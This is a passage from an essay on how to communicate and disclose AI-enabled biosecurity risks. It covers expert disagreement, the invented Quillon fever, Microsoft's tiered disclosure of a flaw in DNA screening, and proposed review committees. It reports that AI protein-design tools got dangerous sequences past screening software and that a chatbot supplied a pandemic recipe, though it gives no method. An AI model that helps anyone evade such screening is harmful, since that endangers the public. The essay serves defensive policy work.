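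Experts also disagree. One of the anonymous specialists interviewed by 80,000 Hours dismissed the fear that chatbots will spread dangerous biotechnology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", while another thought AI might soon be very good at creating biological weapons. A writer who quotes only one of them can make it seem that experts agree the risk is exaggerated, or that they agree it is serious.

The extra confidence matters only for some decisions. If better ventilation in schools is worth its cost when the chance of a terrible hidden scenario is above 20%, the reader should have supported it before any expert spoke. If a much more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 60%, the reader needs the reviewed claim, not just the bare one, to justify it.

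### The case against hints

It is fair to call a hidden scenario unfalsifiable, at least while it stays hidden, because people can't score a prediction they haven't seen. If no attack comes, its believers can say that secrecy worked. *AI 2027*, by contrast, makes concrete predictions and asks critics to do the same, so that people can judge years later who was right.

Critics can also call such warnings self-serving. When Amodei warns that AI could give anyone the skills of a PhD virologist, he is also advertising how capable his company's products are. Snyder-Beattie used his interview to recruit staff for a field his employer funds. These motives don't make either man wrong, and AI companies also have reasons to play down the danger, including the cost of safeguards. Amodei writes that filters that block biological weapons advice account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some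 of Anthropic's models. A reader who suspects self-interest should treat the warning as weak evidence, as in the second row of the table.

The most practical complaint is that hints lead to bad policy debates. Amodei himself argues that much stronger government action should wait for better evidence of concrete danger and for "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules", and legislators can't get either from a hint. Without details, people also tend to imagine the extremes. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that many headlines give the impression that AI is letting anyone who wants sophisticated biological weapons get them. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the popular debate as a false choice between evangelists who consider AI's progress beneficial and pessimists who expect catastrophe.

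Amodei criticises people who consider an AI takeover inevitable for mistaking a vague conceptual argument for proof. He says that people often underestimate how easily a clean-sounding story can turn out to be wrong. The same caution should apply to a biological scenario that only a few colleagues have discussed.

If a sceptic won't believe in the danger until an expert describes it in public, specialists can reply that a responsible expert can't do so. A vague example won't convince the sceptic, and one detailed enough to be convincing may also help an attacker.

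This is a good reason not to publish the mechanism, but the expert can still offer other evidence. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes how the biochemist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande went to the White House in 2023 with a dozen test tubes. They held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The officials saw physical evidence, and the public can learn that the briefing took place without learning what was in the tubes. The briefing didn't prove that a beginner could have done the assembly. Experts who withhold a mechanism should also still say how many people have checked the scenario, what fields they came from and whether any of them disagreed.

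### Historical cases and mirror bacteria

Real events are the easiest substitute for a withheld example because readers can check them. In a footnote about Aum Shinrikyo, Amodei calls Seiichi Endo the cult's leader, but Endo was a follower of its leader, Shoko Asahara. The error doesn't affect Amodei's argument, and anyone with an encyclopedia can catch it. Outsiders couldn't catch a similar error about how a virus behaves if it were in an undisclosed scenario.

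Writers can use history to show that people have wanted these weapons, that states have built them, and how hard a particular threat is to notice or defend against. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that HIV spread for more than 50 years before doctors discovered it. He also compared the cost of attack and defence. After September 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, while scientists recreated the related horsepox virus for about $100,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Even if an attacker had to spend ten times as much to acquire expertise and avoid safeguards, the ratio would still be 1,000 to 1.

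But the ratio doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Amodei argues that the people with the skill to cause a plague have rarely wanted to, and that AI could give that skill to people who do. Past attacks support the first claim, but they can't show what AI will change, so evidence for the second has to come from tests of what people can do with AI.

Writers can also explain why mirror bacteria would be dangerous, because scientists have published the mechanism. Readers can then notice when someone overstates the danger. Amodei writes that mirror life could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth, but the scientists' 2024 warning was about a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Snyder-Beattie expects mirror bacteria to persist almost everywhere in tiny amounts, without taking over whole ecosystems. The risk is alarming even without exaggeration. He put the chance that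 a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not necessarily more than 80%.

The example of mirror bacteria gives little support to fears about lone attackers. The low estimate for creating them is $500 million, while Snyder-Beattie says Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. Amodei allows for this by saying that only an AI far more capable than today's could help someone create mirror bacteria quickly.

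### A disease defined only by its effects

Writers can also invent a disease and leave its biology unexplained, as Bakerlee and Alexanian do with "SARS-CoV-X". Officials often train this way. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by an imaginary AI-generated virus. Such exercises can reveal problems that don't depend on which virus is involved, such as two agencies each expecting the other to take charge.

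Readers can also do calculations with a black box, without knowing what "feature F" is. Suppose each person with Quillon fever would infect 15 others. The outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one person on average, so masks would have to prevent more than 14 out of every 15 infections, or about 93%. Snyder-Beattie says a good reusable respirator filters out 99% of particles, and that if two people both wear one, the number passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000. If he is right, the masks are good enough, and the main problem is getting people to wear them in nearly every risky encounter.

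Snyder-Beattie's team used this method for crops. They asked a researcher to assume that all crops die at the worst point in the harvest cycle and can never be grown again, rather than listing possible attacks. They expected this to be hopeless and planned to make the scenario easier until people could survive it. But the researcher found that the United States could feed its population for 500 years on bacteria grown on natural gas. This would take about 15% of the country's gas production, 6% of its electricity and, according to a later correction, around $500 billion of new infrastructure. Most other countries have less gas and less stored food, and the interviewer doubted that anyone could build the plants fast enough. Still, if the calculation is right, the United States could survive a real attack on crops more easily than the imaginary one, so the team had less reason to know which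 attacks are possible.

The method is much less useful when the defence fails. If the researcher had found that everyone would starve, the team would have had to soften the scenario step by step and decide which version was realistic. Somebody would then have needed to study the actual threats.

A black box also can't show that such a disease is possible or likely, since its inventor can make it as bad as they like. But critics can still dispute a scenario that uses one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged the ending of *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that in a world where AI had cured cancer and ageing by 2029, people would probably have wearable devices that protected them from any infection. His argument didn't depend on which diseases the AI had used, though he admitted that his arguments about biology did not cover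 mirror life. Buterin also wanted everyone to have an AI loyal to them. Commenting on a forum post of the reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo objected that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The wearable devices have the same problem, since they would give little protection if the attacker had designed them.

### Reviewers who give their own judgement

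Writers who can't show readers a scenario can say who has checked it. Amodei thanks Kevin Esvelt and several others for comments on drafts of his essay. This is mildly reassuring, but readers don't learn which parts Esvelt read closely or whether he agreed with them. *AI 2027* received feedback from more than 100 people, described as including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work. That description includes no biologists, so it gives readers no reason to trust the part about diseases.

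GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is a better model. Its author gives low, middle and high estimates of how many people would die each year in epidemics started by lone attackers. The paper lists these alongside estimates from outside reviewers, including six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events. Readers can see how far the reviewers differ from the author and from one another, which an acknowledgement at the end of an essay would not show.

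Review can justify much more confidence in a claim, but only if the reviewers see the withheld details and are willing to reject the claim. Authors usually choose their own reviewers, and friends who share an author's assumptions may miss the author's mistakes. A writer could reduce this problem by including a known sceptic and reporting what that person still disputed.

### Arguments that need no particular pathogen

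The safest argument for a writer to use is one that would hold for many different diseases, as Amodei's central argument would. He argues that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, and that only one of them has to try and succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people gain the ability and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying out an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack within five years is then about 39%. If each person is ten times less likely to attack, it falls to about 5%.

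The result depends heavily on how many people would want to use such weapons if they could, and nobody knows that number. Amodei accepts this, and says the best objection to his view is that the number may be small. Most disturbed individuals might lack the patience for a project that takes months, or dislike a weapon that could infect them too. Learning about a secret pathogen would not settle this question, because it is mainly about how people would behave.

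Such arguments also provide good support for general defences. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists were unsure how and when AI might contribute to an attack, but they agreed on several layers of protection: safeguards in AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for incidents, and preparations to limit the harm if prevention fails.

However, general arguments can hide important differences. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND, who complains that American policy confuses preparing for natural pandemics with defending against engineered agents. An attacker, unlike a natural virus, might deliberately target the victims' weakest point. This difference matters more for vaccines and drugs than for broad-spectrum defences. Snyder-Beattie doubts that scientists can prepare the right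 drug in advance because an attacker has so many options, so he relies on masks and clean air to gain time.

Amodei is less hopeful about defence than Snyder-Beattie. He supports research on masks and air purification but expects their benefit to be limited, because diseases spread by themselves while defenders have to organise large numbers of people very quickly. Snyder-Beattie thinks that walls, filters and masks favour the defender if governments buy enough of them beforehand, though he admits that much of his plan has worked only in theory. Researchers can investigate part of this disagreement without discussing any pathogen. For example, they could study how well the masks still fit after eight or ten hours, which remains an open question. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn his for a full working week when he gave the interview.

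## Telling only those who can act: tiered disclosure and rules for deciding

The public can weigh a general warning about biological weapons without learning how an attack would work. Engineers who maintain a safeguard often need more, because they can't repair it until they know what defeats it. Tiered disclosure therefore gives the public a summary and the engineers the details. American advisers wanted to share the bird flu papers this way in 2012, but nobody could arrange it in time. In October 2025 *Science*, which had handled one of those papers, published a study with tiered access already arranged.

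### How a Microsoft team disclosed a flaw in DNA screening

The Microsoft-led study found that people could use AI design tools to get potentially dangerous sequences past the software DNA companies use to check orders.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann discovered this in autumn 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number at four. At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

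They took his advice. With help from Microsoft's security staff, they followed the custom in computer security of telling the people who can fix a flaw before anyone else.

| Date | Who learned about the flaw |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Leaders of at least two DNA companies, a government official and a few others at the workshop |
| The following ten months | Makers of screening software and other partners, who wrote and tested a fix |
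| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 DNA companies |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preliminary paper that left out much of the data |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science* |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a confidential project lasting two years, but the flaw became public after about 14 months. The most useful feature of the timetable is that most DNA companies learned of the flaw and the fix together. If one of their employees had leaked the news in July 2024, an attacker could have exploited the flaw only until the companies updated their software.

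WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the test designs. Nobody made the designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall praised the work, but pointed out that making the designs to find out might be off limits under the treaties against biological weapons. Some of the data therefore remained sensitive after the companies updated their software, and the team had to decide who else could see it.

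### Who may see the rest

The team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work, and others wanted very little published. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025), Horvitz recalled that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

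The authors responded by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. They put the designs, screening results and software in separate tiers, according to how much each would help a malicious person who already had access to public tools. The designs alone might save such a person some work, but a record of which ones the screening had caught would save more, and so would finished software. Jake Beal, who develops screening software and worked on the project, saw little point in hiding things from someone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours.

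Researchers who want the restricted material go through these steps:

1. The applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. A successful applicant signs an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. An unsuccessful applicant receives a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

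Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the guidance for newcomers discussed earlier, is the technical lead at IBBIS. She said in the podcast that the process should not be hard for people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data. Someone without an institution can explain why. The terms also allow IBBIS to release material when the risk subsides and name other organisations to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely.

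The botulinum researchers had no such arrangement in 2013, and other scientists could not test their claim until they received the bacteria. Under the IBBIS scheme, a sceptic can apply for the data immediately without asking the authors. This partly answers Paul Keim's worry about scientists who impede their rivals. But IBBIS is not fully separate from the researchers. Alexanian is also one of the paper's authors, Microsoft paid for the scheme, and a rival whom IBBIS turned down would have to complain to IBBIS itself.

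The redacted preliminary paper, which included some real results, also convinced scientists who had not been persuaded by general warnings. In January 2025, when only that version was public, Alexanian found that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design were excited by how concrete it was. Other papers they had read on AI and biosecurity contained little data.

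Others want to control access to software and data in a similar way. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access to AI tools that could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. They argue that managed access would also allow oversight of how people use a tool. A developer who runs a tool on its own computers can watch what users do and cut them off, which isn't possible with a secret fact once someone has learned it. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, favours tiers for biological data too, but says it is still unclear how much data the controls would have to cover.

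### The most worried reviewer tends to win

At a workshop, James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and another of the paper's authors, described how the preliminary paper was reviewed. His account appears in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions varied widely with how much risk each person would tolerate. Those who would tolerate the least tended to have the most influence, because researchers writing such papers keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. Reviewers also had no shared terms for different kinds of information hazard, so they could misunderstand each other. Diggans wanted more formal norms for deciding which hazards are significant.

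Suppose eight reviewers consider each item of data, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one. If one objection is enough to remove an item, the authors will remove about 57% of the harmless ones. If it takes two, they will remove about 19%. Requiring two objections adds little risk when dangerous items are easy to recognise. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous item, at least two of the eight will object about 99% of the time.

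The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently and are equally well informed. A lone objector may be the only one who understands a danger, and outvoting that person would then be a mistake. It would be better to have the objector explain what the item would let an attacker do that they could not do already. Tiers also make it easier to give way to an objector, because an item that worries one reviewer can go to IBBIS instead of being withheld from everyone.

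At the same workshop, however, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the ESM3 protein model, said that its outside experts had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. These clear instructions probably helped, but they also excluded the speculative dangers that experts disagree about most. Reviewers following them would have set aside mirror bacteria, for example, because that risk is not immediate.

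Diggans is one of the less worried experts. He told WBHM that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse its products might be close to zero. The figure is reassuring, but it includes only orders that Twist noticed, and his own project had found designs that screening missed.

### Three proposals for deciding

Lewis and colleagues proposed three principles years before the DNA-screening case, and the Microsoft team's choices fit them well. The first is to predict, before work is done, whether it will produce hazardous information. The second is to describe how, and how much, the information would help good and bad actors. The third is to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors.

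Lewis and colleagues give their most detailed advice on the first principle. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous to reveal. Information is also more dangerous if it can make up for something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. When experts are unsure how hazardous something is, they usually favour caution, because underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it.

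They apply the second principle to two cases described earlier. The worst outcome they foresee from the botulinum sequence is a new weapon of terror, so faster work on treatment may justify at least limited disclosure. The worst outcome from the mousepox paper is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilisation, so the reasons for publishing have to be much stronger. In discussing the third principle, they treat nature as one of the bad actors in the bird flu case, because secrecy could help the natural virus by making it harder to monitor, just as publication could help a human attacker.

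These principles cover what a careful person should consider, but not who should decide or how others could object. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a procedure that addresses both questions. He designed it for AI safety research, but most of it could apply to biology.

Under this procedure, a committee considers each request to withhold something. Its members are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a template with five parts:

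- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible that is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, controlled access or another measure could reduce the risk
- how widely to share the material
- a date or condition for considering wider release

For the fourth part, the committee chooses one of four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted people, or delayed release. It then records in a public log the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee is too close to the researchers, or a delay has run past its review date. A challenge leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision.

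The procedure is untested. Navaie has tried a related scoring system on eight AI papers, but he presents the whole code as a proposal that still needs trials. He also expects laboratories to hesitate, because the first to adopt it would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so he would like journals, funders or regulators to require it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of disasters involving AI. Participants supported sharing general findings widely and giving detailed scenarios and figures only to trusted technical bodies. The threat scenarios each recipient receives could depend on their security clearance or legal responsibilities.

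The workshop's most distinctive proposals would protect people who disclose dangers. Someone who reports a danger before a fix exists may face a lawsuit or damage to their reputation, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Participants suggested "safe harbor" rules for people who report in good faith. They also wanted a neutral organisation, independent of government and industry, to receive reports, and gave the example of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which runs that system, is part of the government, but its main advantage is that it does not regulate airlines, so people can report mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them.

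### The procedure applied to an invented concern

Suppose Ana Brandt, a university biologist with no government connections, compares two published papers and concludes that Quillon fever could defeat a safeguard called S. She calls the reason G. S and G don't stand for anything real. Twelve companies maintain S. Brandt has written a memo but has done no experiments.

She recruits a safety reviewer from another university and an outside specialist, and together they fill in Navaie's template.

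| Part of the template | The committee's confidential answer | What the public log reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse | A trained team could use G to defeat S, and the attack could affect a whole country | Nothing |
| Plausibility and harm | If G became public now, a 1 in 500 chance of an attack within ten years, killing about 50,000 people | Nothing |
| Ways to reduce the risk | The companies could repair S in nine months | Nothing |
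| Level of sharing | Controlled access for engineers at the companies and one health agency | "Controlled access" |
| Review | In nine months, or at once if someone else publishes G | The review date |

The log would also record that the committee had withheld a memo and its supporting analysis, and would list three names. It would not mention Quillon fever or S.

Writing down numbers makes Brandt's concern easier to criticise. She estimates a 1 in 500 chance of 50,000 deaths, which gives 100 expected deaths. If the outside specialist thinks the chance is nearer 1 in 50,000, the expected toll falls to one, and they can argue about why their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Without the form, they might have learned only that one of them was more worried.

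The procedure needs some changes to suit Brandt, because she has to tell two reviewers about G before she has a decision on who may know. She can limit the risk by leaving the details out of her first message, as Bakerlee and Alexanian advise, and by describing G only after each reviewer has agreed to keep it secret.

The rule for incomplete forms is a more serious problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats a missing answer as a reason to refuse the restriction. That makes sense when the main worry is a company hiding unflattering results. But if Brandt can't yet estimate the chance of an attack, the rule favours releasing information that nobody can take back. Lewis and colleagues would treat her uncertainty as a reason for caution. A better rule for biology would keep an incomplete case restricted for a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the committee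 finishes its work.

If the log names an outside specialist known for studying a single disease, readers can guess the subject, and a foreign intelligence service would know whom to target. A university could avoid this by publishing the members of one standing committee that handles all its cases, without saying who advised on which. The public would then know who was responsible but have fewer clues about any particular secret.

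### When there is nobody to tell

Horvitz could reach chief executives and a White House adviser within weeks because he was a senior executive at one of the world's largest companies. If Brandt wrote to the 12 companies, they might not reply, or their lawyers might. Alexanian says that even in computer security, where disclosure is routine, some researchers complain of mistreatment after reporting flaws in devices such as pacemakers.

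The three proposals help Brandt to different degrees. Lewis and colleagues would have her look for the recipients who could do the most good, but she may not know who they are. Navaie's committee can approve sharing the memo with engineers, but it can't make them read it. The neutral organisation that Jackson and colleagues describe would help most, because its staff would know the right engineers and it would be harder for a company to ignore. IBBIS wants to build something like this for AI developers so that, before publishing a discovery, they can warn the people who need to respond.

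Legal protection also needs limits. A law that protected every disclosure made in good faith would protect a researcher who posted G on a public forum and sincerely believed that openness is always safer. A narrower rule could protect Brandt only when she reports to a designated organisation or to someone who maintains S. If neither responds within a set time, she could report to a second organisation, preferably in another country, without losing her protection.

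A recipient in one country may also be of little use in another. Some of the 12 companies are foreign, and Brandt's government might want to repair S at home but keep G secret abroad. An international nonprofit has less reason to favour one country, but it can't order anyone to act.

### Leaks

Every additional recipient might reveal the secret. If each person who knows has an independent chance *q* of letting it out in a given year, the chance that *n* people leak it within *t* years is

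1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ.

The table uses an invented figure of 1% a year for each person.

| People who know | Leak within nine months | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 7% | 18% | 63% |
| 100 | 53% | 87% | More than 99% |

The real rate could be much higher or lower, and people in the same office don't leak independently. But the pattern supports the Microsoft team's decision to tell a small group while the flaw was open and the large group once a fix was available. Brandt could do the same by telling one engineer at each of two companies, waiting until they have a repair that works, and then sending it to the other ten companies.

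The table also shows that tiered disclosure is a poor way to keep a secret for decades. Even if only five careful people know it, the chance of a leak within ten years is 39%. Tiered disclosure works best when the secret only has to last until the recipients finish a particular job.

Dividing the information helps because most recipients don't need all of it. An engineer can repair S without knowing which disease prompted the work, and a health official can plan for the failure of S without knowing about G. Jackson and colleagues' participants thought the general structure of a risk estimate was often more useful to share than its figures, which may be more sensitive. Agreements like those IBBIS uses also deter careless or ambitious scientists, though they would not stop a spy.

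No access scheme can bind people who never join it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools post them on their own websites and don't care about formal publication. If one of them discovers G independently, Brandt's agreements won't stop that person from publishing it. Her committee was therefore right to plan an immediate review if someone else publishes.

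### When the recipients can't fix it

The DNA-screening flaw was unusually easy to handle because it came from software that a few organisations maintained, and they could write an update within months. It was more like the computer flaws that Shevlane and Dafoe contrast with biological threats than like a new disease.

Suppose instead that the engineers read Brandt's memo and tell her that nobody can repair S. Telling the other companies would now increase the risk of a leak and achieve almost nothing. The people who can still act are those who could replace S, restrict something an attacker would need, or pay for broad-spectrum defences. Some of them may not need to know about G. A minister deciding whether to buy respirators needs to know how likely S is to fail and how many people the respirators would protect. An independent specialist who has read the memo could confirm the likelihood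 of failure to the minister without explaining the reasons for it.

The review date also becomes harder to set. If the committee has promised to release the memo once companies repair S, and they never can, the restriction lasts forever without anyone deciding that it should. With a fixed date, someone has to reconsider the restriction. They might tighten it, because better technology can make old information more dangerous, or they might find that the danger was exaggerated or that S is no longer used.

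Partial repairs need similar care. Alexanian expects AI tools to put more pressure on screening as their designs become less like anything in nature, and thinks DNA companies will need to keep responding. Data that is safe to release after one update could become sensitive again if it helps someone defeat the next. IBBIS would have to consider future tools as well as present ones before moving anything to a less restricted tier, since it can't reverse the decision.

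Some recipients could act but choose not to. A company may decide that repairing S costs too much, particularly if customers can't see the difference. In computer security, researchers can put pressure on such a company by threatening to publish. Brandt can't credibly make that threat if publishing G would endanger the public. She could tell the company's regulator, its insurer or its largest customers that it has refused to fix a serious weakness, without saying what the weakness is. They would have to trust her, but a signed finding from the committee would give them more reason to.

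### Committees drawn from one circle

A committee can follow every rule and still consist of people who think alike. Navaie requires a reviewer with no connection to the study, but biosecurity is a small field, and that person may have trained with the lead researcher, depend on the same funder and have read the same alarming papers. Alexanian, for example, co-wrote the newcomers' guidance, worked on the 80,000 Hours interviews, helped write the DNA-screening paper and works for the organisation that controls its data. Nothing suggests she has done any of this badly, but a mistaken assumption shared by her and her colleagues could affect all four.

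The appeal rule is weaker than it looks, because up to half of the appeal committee can come from the original one. Suppose a committee of six has three original members who still support the restriction and three new members who are each as likely to support it as to oppose it. Upholding the restriction takes four votes, so only one new member has to agree, which has an 87.5% chance of happening. If all six members were new and equally undecided, the chance of four or more votes would be about 34%.

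An entirely new committee would be fairer, but three more people would learn the secret. For most research, the extra risk is probably worth taking. For the few most dangerous cases, a university could keep the committee small and choose its members more carefully. The university could include an immunologist or an engineer whose career doesn't depend on biosecurity, and ask that person to look for a reason the threat would fail. The mirror bacteria group recruited specialists this way, and some of them doubted the idea at first.

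Jackson and colleagues' participants would also separate the people who help a developer from those who audit it. They thought a small oversight body could act quickly but might struggle to earn trust, while a broad one would have more legitimacy but give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Their example of a broad body was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates of risk. In a biosecurity committee, the need for consensus may instead favor caution, as Diggans found when the most cautious reviewers prevailed.

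Outsiders would also have trouble using the right to appeal. From the public log, they could tell that a review was overdue or that all three signatories worked for the same funder, but not that Brandt had overestimated the chance of an attack, which is the mistake most likely to matter. Only someone who has read the memo can make that objection, so the committee would need to give a critic access before the review date and publish whether the critic still disagreed.
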